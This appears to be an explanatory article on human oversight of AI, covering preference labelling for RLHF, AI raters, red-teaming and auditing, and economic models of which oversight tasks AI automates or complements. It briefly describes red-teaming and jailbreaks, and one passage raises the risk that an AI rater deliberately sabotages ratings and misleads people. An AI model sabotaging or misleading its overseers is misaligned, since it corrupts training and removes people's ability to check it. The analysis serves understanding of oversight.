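# Which human oversight tasks survive growing AI assistance

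## What human overseers do and where AI now helps

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the work people do to find out whether an AI system behaves acceptably, and to change something if it does not. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 seminar at the German computer science centre Schloss Dagstuhl, defines it as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them to reduce risk sufficiently, typically while the system is running. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk. People also make many judgements about an AI system during training and testing, before anyone uses it. The wider term "oversight task" covers both stages and means work that produces a judgement about an AI system or its output, which someone then uses to train, test, approve or correct the system.

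Raters, red-teamers and auditors all do such tasks, with different materials and for different customers.

A rater (also called an "annotator" or "labeller" in the data trade) receives a prompt, two or more responses that AI models wrote to it, and written instructions. The rater returns a preference label, which records the response they consider better. The customer is usually the team training the model, though evaluators use the same kind of label to compare finished models. Some raters are crowd workers who work for an hour or two on a platform such as Prolific. Others work full-time. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese-language training data, employed 29 professionals with bachelor's degrees, who each completed about forty three-way comparisons a day.

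A red-teamer receives access to a model and tries to make it fail or cause harm, stopping short of actual harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind approaches this for deliberate misuse. The developer writes down why its safeguards should suffice, and the red team attacks the assumptions in that argument. A real attacker may put in far more effort than any test team, so the developer compensates by telling the team exactly how the safeguards work, or by loosening them. It also helps to keep the team separate from the people who built the safeguards, who may share each other's blind spots. The red team reports attacks that worked, such as a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse), with some indication of how hard they were to find. The developer uses these findings to repair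 the safeguards and includes them in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe. Red-teaming can measure how difficult it is to get at a dangerous capability, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows well how to convert that difficulty into an overall level of risk.

An auditor investigates a model, or the record of what a model did, and reports a finding. In an alignment audit, the auditor checks whether the model has harmful or hidden tendencies and reports to whoever decides about further training or release. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes some reasons this work can be hard for people. An auditor looking into suspicious activity may never have seen the code before, and it is difficult to stay alert for rare problems when nearly all the material is fine. Not all auditors are experts.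 Langer and colleagues describe ordinary users who investigate and publicise the failures of systems they use, and who sometimes find harms that formal audits miss, particularly to marginalised groups.

### From a preference label to a trained model

Preference labels matter because developers use them to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic procedure. A developer starts with a language model that can only continue a text and trains it on example exchanges until it answers questions. Raters then compare the model's responses, and the developer uses their labels to train a second model, the reward model, which scores a response to a prompt with a single number. Finally, the language model generates many responses, the reward model scores them, and the training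 algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

A short formula connects the label to the number. In the standard form that *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives, it reads:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, r is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers y₁. If both responses have the same score, that probability is one half. It rises to about 73% if y₁ scores one point higher, and to about 88% if y₁ scores two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices.

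The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a label doesn't show whether either response was good in absolute terms. Lambert likewise notes that the chosen response in the data doesn't have to be correct, only better than the alternative, so two wrong answers still yield a usable label.

It also follows that errors raters share do more harm than random ones. Raters judge a limited number of pairs, and the reward model then scores a great many responses that no person reads. Individual raters' random errors mostly average out in the training data, but the reward model learns shared errors as part of what "better" means. UK AISI lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as possible sources of shared error. Lambert mentions more mundane ones, such as preferring long answers and judging a response by its opening words.

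### The eight steps of a labelling job

A labelling job has eight steps: write the guideline, choose the prompts, read the responses, check facts, compare the responses to pick the better one, record a label, settle disagreements, and audit a sample. The rater typically does only the middle four, from reading the responses to recording the label.

For example, in *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied when AI agents share more private information than they should. These agents can read someone's email, calendar and files and then act for them. The researchers showed raters two messages that agents had written in the same situation and asked which was better.

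The guideline has to define "better" before anyone starts rating. Tamber and colleagues simplified their instructions over internal practice runs and three small pilots, and gave each rater a practice item. Guidelines can be quite specific. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of preference labels, asked people rating code to consider whether it had enough comments to be readable, and people rating non-English tasks to mark down responses in the wrong language. In commercial work, the model developer and the data vendor agree on the guidelines, which Lambert describes as intricate and full of corner cases and priorities.

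Choosing the prompts includes choosing which responses to compare. In the privacy project, language models did nearly all of this, inventing the scenarios and writing the candidate messages. Someone also has to decide which rater gets which prompts. *Cheems* assigned them according to each rater's expertise and track record.

Reading the responses is part of a rater's work, and what raters are given to read limits what they can judge. Tamber and colleagues asked raters whether each message left out anything relevant. The raters had a short story, the user's instruction and the two messages, but not the long record of emails and files the agent had consulted, so they mostly judged omissions by checking what the other message included.

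The rater then checks facts, because a rater who skips this step is judging how convincing an answer sounds. The *Cheems* raters could use any tools they liked to check.

Comparing messages means weighing their merits against each other, which is separate from noticing those merits. For example, a rater may have to decide whether a message that leaks a medical detail is worse than one so discreet that it omits what the recipient needs to know.

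The label records that decision, often on a scale. A common scale runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, while scales with an even number of points have no tie option. According to Lambert, developers often reduce the answer to A or B for training. The privacy project also required a written reason for every label.

Projects handle disagreement between raters in different ways. *HelpSteer3-Preference* took three to five independent ratings per item, averaged the three that agreed most and rounded the result. At *Cheems*, raters discussed disputed cases with reference to the guideline and escalated any they couldn't resolve, ultimately to the people developing the algorithm. Tamber and colleagues recruited more raters when there was no clear majority. Averaging the closest scores discards the outlier, whose rater may have been careless or may have been the only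 one to spot the error.

Finally, someone audits a sample of the labels. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, senior reviewers spot-checked every batch. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) mixed attention tests into the training tasks, asked for written justifications, and removed more than 350 raters who kept failing the checks. This differs from an alignment audit, which examines a model rather than raters and their labels.

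### Four ways in for AI

The judge in an oversight task is whoever makes the judgement. AI can replace or assist the judge, choose which items the judge receives, or check the judge's work. The privacy project used AI in all four ways.

AI raters, which are AI models that score or compare AI outputs in place of a person, now supply many of the preference labels that used to come from people. Tamber and colleagues used one during training. People judged one pair of messages per scenario and gave reasons for their labels. The AI rater made the remaining comparisons, using those labels and reasons to guide its judgments of new messages that the model in training produced for the same scenario. Lambert reports, however, that leading developers still regard their human data as a competitive advantage.

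AI raters can replace people on some items without replacing them on all. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) use "hybridisation" to mean combining judgements that people and AI raters make separately. This can involve averaging the two, but more often each item goes to either people or an AI rater. Their method runs the AI rater many times on the same item and uses the share of runs that agree as a measure of confidence. If confidence is above a threshold, the AI rater's verdict stands. Otherwise, the item goes to people.

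In rater assistance, a person still judges but first receives AI-produced material, such as evidence, a critique, a candidate answer or a verdict. *PlaylistEval* (2026) tested how well AI models judge answers about very long videos by comparing their judgements with those of human raters. So that the raters would not have to watch everything, an AI model retrieved the moments relevant to each part of the question and each sentence of the answer. The interface also underlined the differences between the two answers. The AI went through most of the material, and the raters still compared the answers. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking assistant that could do much more. Its output ranged from a list of search results to a verdict with a confidence score, and how much it helped depended on which of these the rater saw.

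The timing of AI help also matters. In the privacy project, the rater first committed to a label and a reason. The rater then saw an AI-written summary that listed which pieces of information each message contained, without commenting on them, and could revise the answer. This order was meant to catch anything the rater had missed without steering the initial judgement.

AI can also influence the result by selecting which items people judge, even if it doesn't affect any individual judgement. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* describes the original 2017 version of RLHF as using several reward models and sending people the comparisons on which the models disagreed most. Tamber and colleagues instead selected largely for agreement. A pair reached their raters only if three language models all found both messages sensible, all three found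 that at least one message leaked, and a majority agreed on which was better. This saves paying people to look at useless pairs, but a leak that even one of the three models failed to flag might never reach a person.

In the same project, an AI model helped check the raters by reading every written explanation and flagging the vague ones. Staff then reviewed the raters with many flags and decided whom to remove. Raters can also use AI without permission. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* lists suspected use of AI tools to write the justifications among its grounds for removal. If such use goes unnoticed, AI will have produced part of a dataset that everyone believes is human.

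The same four routes exist outside labelling. Shah and colleagues mention both manual and automated red-teaming. UK AISI expects automated filters to flag suspicious activity for people to confirm. It also wants trials of AI tools that would help those people, including tests of the risks the tools bring.

### Why the question arises now

Overseers now use AI partly because the material has become harder to judge. Lambert reports that responses in training datasets have grown much longer since the first chat models, and that newer ones often contain extended reasoning. The greater problem is that raters may be unable to evaluate a response even if they have the patience to read all of it. UK AISI gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the gap between system and overseer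 widens. They conclude that for sufficiently powerful systems, a developer cannot rely on human overseers alone and has to use AI in the oversight itself.

AI raters have also become good. Jain and colleagues had an AI rater and crowd raters check the factual accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, and individual crowd raters were right 75.1% of the time. AI raters are far cheaper per label too, so developers need a reason to keep paying people for this work.

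The crowd raters in this comparison, however, had passed a filter for general competence, not for skill at checking facts, and they improved considerably with practice in later rounds. The answer key came from other, high-quality human raters. The AI rater therefore did better than typical paid raters by a standard that more careful people had set, but this test could not measure whether it would also do better than those people.

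Jain and colleagues nevertheless acknowledge that AI raters may become better across the board, and give three reasons to keep people involved if that happens. People may retain skills that AI raters lack, or at least make different mistakes. People are also the authority on what people want. Finally, an AI rater might deliberately sabotage the ratings. Each improvement in AI raters weakens the first reason. The second does not obviously depend on how accurate AI raters are, because it concerns authority. The risk of sabotage probably grows, because an AI rater capable enough to take over from people is also better placed to mislead them.

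## When an oversight task is automated and when it is complemented

AI automates an oversight task when it performs the task without a person judging each item. It complements the task when people still do the judging and their work becomes more valuable, either because AI helps them or because it has taken over related tasks. People often disagree about which is happening because some are talking about a single step, some about a task and others about a whole job.

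### Steps, tasks and jobs

A step is part of a task, such as finding a source. A task ends in a judgement, such as a verdict that a sentence is false. A job is the work an employer hires someone to do, usually several tasks. When Jain and colleagues' fact-checking assistant returned only a list of search results, it automated a step, and the rater still performed the task. An AI rater that gives the verdict itself automates the task. A crowd worker who only checks facts then loses the job, while an auditor with other duties keeps it and spends the time on those.

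The same software can therefore automate a task and still look like augmentation at the level of the occupation. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Gans describes a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and can spend more time on diagnosis. Employers may also redesign the job afterwards. In Gans's example, a hospital whose AI reads the images could have one doctor handle consultations and supervise the AI, or it could hire a specialist to supervise it.

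One usable rule for dividing work into tasks is to split a task whenever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used this rule in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) to list over sixty tasks involved in AI research. It found the standard American database of jobs, O\*NET, far too coarse for this purpose, with entries such as "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". By the same rule, fact-checking should be at least two tasks: finding the evidence and deciding whether it settles the claim.

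Epoch AI also rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works from end to end with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large chunks of the work and a person makes the decisions. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has applied this scale to its own research. According to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*, the company put more than 90% of the work at level 3 or 4 in August 2026, including 26% at level 4. Even level 4 work includes an oversight task, because a person still approves the output.

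### Three meanings of "complement"

In economics, AI complements people's work if it raises the value of that work. This often happens when AI speeds up everything around one human activity, which then holds up the rest. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, employees' AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so human attention became the bottleneck. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review of that code, an oversight task, became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Automating the writing therefore made reviewers scarcer. Anthropic was studying itself and its own product, so other employers may see a much smaller effect.

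Researchers who study decisions set a different standard, team complementarity, which requires a person and an AI together to judge more accurately than the better of the two alone. This standard is hard to meet. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which human-AI pairs generally did better than people working alone but on average did worse than the better partner alone.

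The third meaning comes from usage statistics, which usually call it "augmentation". In its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic separates users who collaborate with the model from users who delegate to it. This measure describes how people interact with the model, but it doesn't show whether the result was more accurate or whether the user's skill became more valuable.

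A task can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, an employee might give an agent a single instruction, receive a finished program and review it. This counts as automation in the usage statistics, but the economist sees a complement because the review is now the scarce part.

Suppose a rater discusses a doubtful claim with a chatbot for ten rounds before giving a verdict. This counts as augmentation in usage statistics. If the rater alone is right 75% of the time, the chatbot alone 88%, and the two together 82%, the chatbot makes the rater more accurate. But the developer would get better labels from the chatbot alone, so there is no team complementarity.

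In hybridisation, people and an AI rater each label the items they judge better. The combined labels can be more accurate than those either could produce alone, even though the two never interact and people delegate the AI's items to it entirely.

Team complementarity can also lower the value of someone's skill. If an AI assistant lets any careful novice check medical claims as well as a doctor can, and the novice and AI together are more accurate than the AI alone, the pair passes the accuracy test. But the developer then stops paying doctors' rates, because the assistant has become a substitute for the doctors' skill.

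### How five schemes sort the same tasks

Economists have several schemes for predicting how machines affect work, and the usage statistics supply another. None was designed for oversight, so it helps to try them on three very different tasks: checking whether a sentence is true, choosing the better of two poems, and deciding whether a new model is ready for release.

The oldest of the schemes, from Autor, Levy and Murnane in 2003, divides tasks into routine and non-routine. Computers take over the routine ones, which follow a procedure that a programmer can write down, such as reconciling a bank statement. This distinction is now much less useful for oversight, because preference labelling can automate judgements that nobody can codify. For example, a developer can train a reward model on people's choices between poems without anyone writing down what makes one poem better than another,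 although the model may not judge poems well.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2019 framework, which Gans summarises, describes how automation and innovation affect labour overall. Machines displace people from some tasks, while innovation creates new tasks at which people have the advantage. Productivity gains may also increase demand for the product. In a model by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, described in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026), a fully automated task moves its entire wage bill from labour to capital, whatever the gain in productivity. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* gives an example of new work, reporting that setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% to 22% of interactive AI sessions at Anthropic between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework does not predict whether the losses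 or the gains for labour will be larger.

Exposure scores measure where AI could be useful. Imas explains the best-known version, by Eloundou and colleagues, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* A task counts as exposed if access to a language model would at least halve the time a person needs to do it. By this measure, about 19% of American workers could see half or more of their tasks affected. Exposed tasks will not necessarily disappear, though readers often assume they will. Fact-checking is exposed if a search tool halves the time it takes, even if a person still makes every judgment about what is true.

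Scores also vary with the method. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compared this theoretical exposure with observed exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude. It also compared both with the share of tasks that about 9,700 Claude users said AI could do entirely on its own. The users' estimates were higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure. Heavy users and programmers were overrepresented in the sample.

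Imas's more basic objection is that averaging exposure over a job's tasks assumes that automating one has no effect on the others, and hides how many tasks there are. An employer saves a whole wage only by automating the last task a worker has, so jobs with few tasks are the most attractive to automate. Imas compares long-haul truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, with management consultants, who do seven or eight different things. A crowd rater who only compares answers is like the driver, while an auditor looks more like the consultant.

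*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) examines how automation's effects on wages and employment depend on which tasks it removes. If it removes an occupation's simpler tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify, wages rise and employment falls. If it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so employment rises and wages fall. The paper's main example is accounting and inventory clerks, who both lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their number in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical inflation-adjusted hourly wage rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks were left with counting and stocking, and over the same period their number grew from about 540,000 to 1.48 million while their wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43. The same pattern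 held across 303 occupations.

One problem with applying this to oversight is that Autor and Thompson estimate a task's expertise from the words in its description, treating uncommon, field-specific words as signs of expertise. "Choose the better poem" and "decide whether to release the model" contain no such words, so the measure would probably rate both tasks as inexpert. That seems wrong, at least for the release decision.

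Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) sorts conversations into five types. Two count as automation: "directive", where the user hands over a task, and "feedback loop", where the user sends the result back for changes. The other three, "task iteration", "validation" and "learning", count as augmentation. The first figures were 57% augmentation and 43% automation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Automation later moved ahead, but by November 2025 Anthropic found augmentation leading again, by 52% to 45%. Augmentation was at 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*. These figures cover the Claude.ai chat product, whereas Anthropic found that automated use dominated in traffic from companies that build Claude into their own software.

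How often people prompt the AI during a task depends largely on the product. In the June report, a typical chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds, while a typical session that did so in Claude Code, a tool for longer independent work, had a single human prompt. The requests were similar, so a shift between products can look like a change in what people are willing to delegate.

Applied to the three oversight tasks, the schemes give these results:

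| Scheme | Checking a fact | Choosing the better poem | Approving a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine or non-routine | Routine for simple look-ups, non-routine when sources conflict | Non-routine | Non-routine, except for confirming that the model passed its tests |
| Displacement and new tasks | AI displaces raters on clear claims; auditing its verdicts is new work | AI displaces raters wherever the developer accepts its choices | Little displacement; checking AI-written summaries of test results is new work |
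| Exposure | High, because AI speeds up the search | Low if a person must still read both poems | High for reading the evidence, low for the decision |
| Expertise of what remains | Rises if people keep the disputed claims | Changes little, as there is no simpler part to remove | Rises if AI only prepares the evidence; falls if AI also makes the recommendation |
| Usage data | Automation if the user asks for a verdict, augmentation if the user asks for a check on their own | The same | Automation if the user asks for a summary, however long they deliberate afterwards |

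Some of the disagreement in the table is only apparent, because the schemes measure different things. For example, fact-checking can be highly exposed, mostly automated in the usage data, and better paid than before, all at the same time. The disagreement about poems is real and comes from the outdated assumption that a computer needs explicit rules.

The schemes also make conflicting predictions about pay and employment. The usual task models and exposure forecasts predict that two occupations that lose similar tasks will fare similarly. Autor and Thompson predict that the two can move in opposite directions, as the clerks did. But their prediction assumes that each worker in an occupation performs all its remaining tasks. That is plausible for auditors, who need to know the whole case, but it fits crowd labelling badly, because a platform can send every item to a different person. When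 AI takes the easy items, the platform can give the hard ones to specialists and stop using everyone else. The usual task models, which assign each task separately, may describe raters better.

Afroogh and colleagues instead recommend who should do a task, based on the risk from a mistake and the complexity of the work. AI should handle simple, low-risk tasks on its own. For complex, high-risk tasks, people should lead and AI should criticise their reasoning. Comparing poems would usually be complex but low-risk, so people and AI should collaborate, while approving a release would put AI in the critic's role. Their rule that people should never work entirely without AI is doubtful, because a medical study they cite found that for some intermediate-risk patients it was better not to use AI at all.

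### What it means for a task to survive

People may still be needed because the judgements would be worse without them. A developer can test this by having the AI system judge some items alone and comparing the quality of the judgements with and without people. The result holds only for the AI system tested, and people may not be needed with a better one.

Whether people are still paid to do a task depends on budgets as well as accuracy. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, where people described few layoffs but reduced hiring. A task can therefore be disappearing from paid work while everyone who does it keeps their job. Wilmers and colleagues found a related change at Anthropic itself, where junior technical positions made up a smaller share of hiring.

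Finally, a rule may require human oversight, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. A company may also require a named manager to approve each release. Such rules stay in force until someone changes them, however accurate AI becomes.

Whether an oversight task is required or paid for can have nothing to do with whether it improves quality. A manager who signs whatever an AI-written summary recommends is paid to give a required approval that adds nothing to quality. Ordinary users who catch what formal audits miss do improve quality, though nobody pays them and no rule requires their work. A developer might also keep paying human raters for a while after an AI rater has surpassed them, out of caution or because a contract has not ended.

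Of the three meanings of "complement", the economists' is most closely tied to pay. Even so, a task can become more valuable per hour while providing far fewer hours of work.

### A worked example in labour hours

Suppose a developer needs 100,000 preference labels, and raters spend three minutes on each, or 5,000 hours in total. An AI rater then takes over 80% of the items. The remaining 20,000 are the hard ones and take people six minutes each, so human labeling time falls by 60%, to 2,000 hours.

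For human hours to return to 5,000, the developer would have to order 2.5 times as many labels, 250,000 in all, with the same proportion of hard items. More generally, if AI takes a share *a* of the items and each remaining item takes *m* times as long as the old average, volume has to grow by a factor of

g = 1 / ((1 − a) × m)

The factor rises to 5 if the AI rater handles 90% of the items instead of 80%. It falls to 1 if the hard items take fifteen minutes each instead of six, which means human raters lose no hours.

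Whether volume grows that much depends on how strongly demand responds to price, which economists call elasticity. Imas gives the example of a calculator factory whose workers become ten times as productive. The firm needs only a tenth of its workers if customers buy about the same number of calculators at the lower price, but it hires more if they buy far more calculators. In the labelling example, suppose AI labels cost almost nothing and raters' hourly pay stays the same. The average cost of a label then falls by 60%. With an elasticity of exactly 1, the developer orders 2.5 times as many labels and people work as many hours as before. With an elasticity of 0.5, it orders about 1.6 times as many and people work roughly 3,200 hours.

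Higher pay for the remaining work makes it harder to recover the lost hours. Suppose the hard items need specialists at twice the hourly rate. The cost of a label then falls by only 20%, and with an elasticity of 1 the developer orders 1.25 times as many. Total spending on human labels returns to its original level but pays for 2,500 hours instead of 5,000. Recovering all the hours would take an elasticity of about 4. Autor and Thompson assume an elasticity above 1 in their model, but acknowledge that limited demand could be another reason why the number of accounting clerks fell.

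New tasks would probably not replace the lost hours of human work. The developer will want people to check some of the 80,000 AI labels, but checking a 2% sample at three minutes per label takes only 80 hours. People would have to check 60,000 labels to reach 3,000 hours, and the AI rater would then save no time.

Extra volume creates human work only if it contains items that people have to judge. In Tamber and colleagues' privacy project, the AI rater worked from one human label per scenario, so a longer training run on the same scenarios would have needed more labels from the AI rater but no more from people.

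## What AI has taken over in preference labelling

In several recent labelling projects, AI raters do most of the reading and comparing. People still write the instructions, judge many of the closest pairs and label the samples used to check the AI rater's quality. Expert contractors have also begun writing down in advance what a good answer must contain.

### How AI feedback trains a model

With AI feedback, the reward model learns from an AI rater's preference labels much as it would from human ones.

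AI preference labelling goes back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. Its developers wrote a list of principles in ordinary language. A model used the principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and an AI rater used them to choose between pairs of answers. The reward model learned from a mixture of human and AI preferences, so people still did some of the labelling. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that Anthropic did not compare the two kinds of feedback directly, so it remained unclear whether AI labels could replace human ones.

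Lee and colleagues at Google ran that comparison. They gave an AI rater instructions, a text and two responses, and asked it to reason in writing about which response was better. They then asked for a final answer of "1" or "2" and recorded the probability the model assigned to each. The order of the responses can sway an AI rater, so they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. This gave a graded label, such as 0.6 to 0.4, whereas a human rater would have picked one response.

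Human evaluators compared the finished models with a baseline trained without reinforcement learning. On summaries of Reddit posts, they preferred the model trained on AI labels to the baseline 71% of the time, and the model trained on human labels 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference between the two trained models was statistically significant, and evaluators who compared them directly split almost evenly. The model trained on AI labels did better on harmlessness, with 88% of its responses judged harmless, against 76% for the model trained on human labels and 64% for the baseline.

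Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels also cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. But they trained small models, now several generations old, on fairly simple tasks. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), a project on labelling e-commerce data, cites conflicting results from earlier research, in which models trained on AI labels consistently did worse across several tasks than models trained on human labels.

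Lee and colleagues also tested a "direct" version without preference labels, in which the AI rater scores each new response from 1 to 10 during training and there is no separate reward model. The score is an average weighted by probability, so a rater that assigns 60% probability to 8 and 40% to 7 gives 7.6. Evaluators preferred the resulting model to the baseline 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on dialogue. Direct scoring also avoids a weakness of ordinary reward models, which are trained on responses from an early version of the model and become less reliable as the model's writing changes during training.

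### The present mix of human and AI labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) is a family of reward models from the Chinese developer Skywork, built in two stages. In the first stage, people follow a strict protocol to produce "gold" labels, and language models guided by those human preferences produce "silver" ones. The developers train a reward model on the silver labels, test it against the gold ones, and send new pairs that resemble its mistakes for labelling. In the second stage, two reward models, one of them trained only on verified human data, select further data on a large scale without any people. The human labels therefore serve mostly to check and guide the AI labels.

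Other projects divide the pairs by difficulty. *VA-Judger* (2026) is a reward model for AI-generated video with sound, and its developers first relied on Google's Gemini for supervision. They then ran a pilot on 200 hard pairs, in which the two clips were of similar quality. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the same clip as people only 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the true figure could plausibly be from 53% to 67%, but even 67% is poor. The developers had people label all 9,146 hard pairs.

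At the other extreme, people can finish their part before the labelling starts. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), people state the goals for a traffic-control system, and an AI rater then labels every pair of traffic episodes. Any pair the rater isn't confident about is left out of the data.

It is harder to tell what the largest American developers do, because they buy human work through data vendors that use codenames and confidentiality agreements. Contractors often don't know whose model they are training. Spending shows that demand for people remains strong. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, report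 that the vendor Handshake's annualised revenue from AI training has risen from $550 million to nearly $1 billion. Contractors also write, record and caption material, so these sums don't show how many preference labels still come from people.

### Sending people the AI's likely mistakes

If AI labels are cheap and mostly right, the obvious plan is to use people only where the AI is wrong, but it is hard to find those places without having people check everything. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, proposes using a reward model to find them.

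An AI rater, GPT-4o in the main experiments, first labels every pair. A reward model learns from those labels and then scores the same pairs. For each pair the researchers calculate

Δ = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

where r is the reward model's score, x is the prompt, and "chosen" and "rejected" are the AI rater's verdicts. A large positive Δ means that the label fits a strong pattern in the data. If Δ is near zero, the reward model found no clear reason to prefer either response. A negative Δ means that the label conflicts with what the reward model learned from the others.

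The researchers rank all the pairs by Δ. They assume the labels at the very bottom are wrong and reverse them without human review. People label a batch of the pairs just above those. The researchers then train a new reward model on the human labels and the AI labels from the upper part of the ranking. Each human label appears several times in the training data so that a few corrections can outweigh many AI labels. The cycle repeats for about five rounds.

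To save more labour, this whole process runs on a random quarter of the dataset, and the final reward model labels the rest. With 100,000 pairs, a 6% human share means 6,000 human labels, all from a set of 25,000 pairs. People therefore label about one in four of those pairs.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on two public datasets, HH-RLHF (conversations with an AI assistant) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o agreed with the human labels 74.7% of the time, and the reward model reached 89.6% agreement after people had labelled 6% of the data. On TL;DR, agreement rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after people had labelled 7%. Labelling the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped only marginally. Without any human labels, agreement was still about 75% on both datasets after five rounds of the procedure.

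They then trained language models on the different sets of labels and measured how often each beat a baseline model that had no preference training:

| Labels used in training | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Win rate on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus targeted human labels (RLTHF) | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

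An AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, picked the winners. It may share some of GPT-4o's preferences, which would raise the scores of any model trained mostly on GPT-4o's labels. Shared preferences can't fully explain the method's lead, because the model trained only on GPT-4o's labels did worst on both datasets. Xu and colleagues think their method beat the fully human labels because it leaves out doubtful pairs, where human labels are often noisy. A lead of about two points with an AI judge is still weak evidence that 6% human labelling is better than 100%.

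The human labels also came from the existing datasets, so the experiment did not test how well raters work when they see only difficult pairs, or whether seeing the AI's label first would sway them.

The method is also much worse at exposing mistakes that the AI rater makes consistently than those it makes inconsistently. The reward model learns a consistent mistake as a pattern, so the affected pairs get a high Δ and go to the top of the ranking, where people check fewer than one in a thousand.

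### Ignorance and disagreement

An AI rater's label for a pair can be uncertain because the rater has too little information about what people would say, or because people themselves disagree. More human labels help in the first case, but they can't remove real disagreement. The usual measures of confidence don't distinguish between these causes. For example, Jain and colleagues measure the share of repeated runs that agree, which could be low for either reason.

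Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tries to separate the sources of uncertainty in an AI rater's judgments. Lail's model starts from the rater's prediction of how a group of people would split on an item and treats it as equivalent to a certain number of human labels. That number is higher when the rater seems to know that kind of item better. Real labels are added to it, so another label helps most when an item has few labels and an unreliable prediction.

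He tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When a tenth of the items could be sent for more labels, choosing them by ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty. However, picking the items with the fewest labels did about as well. The AI rater was roughly equally unfamiliar with all the items, so the test couldn't show whether measuring its familiarity adds anything.

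Asking an AI rater how sure it is does not help much. Lail gave an AI rater descriptions of weighted dice and asked it to predict how 100 rolls would come out. It reported an average confidence of 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, but a confidence of 15 when the description gave the bias away almost completely and its predictions were nearly perfect. *HyPAC* (2026), a system that divides annotation between AI models and human experts while keeping errors below a set limit, also worked better with a score calculated from the model's word probabilities than with its self-reported confidence.

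A router can use a weighted random draw to decide which pairs go to a person. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) gives each pair a probability of going to a person, which falls as the cost of labelling that pair rises. A pair that looks easy can still reach a person occasionally, which gives the developer some chance of catching confident mistakes.

The same methods can reduce the work of auditing an AI rater. *Metric Match* (2026) uses several AI models' scores to pick a small set of texts for people to label, so that the set gives an accurate estimate of how closely the AI rater matches human scores. These labels test the AI rater and may never enter the training data.

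### From choosing answers to writing rubrics

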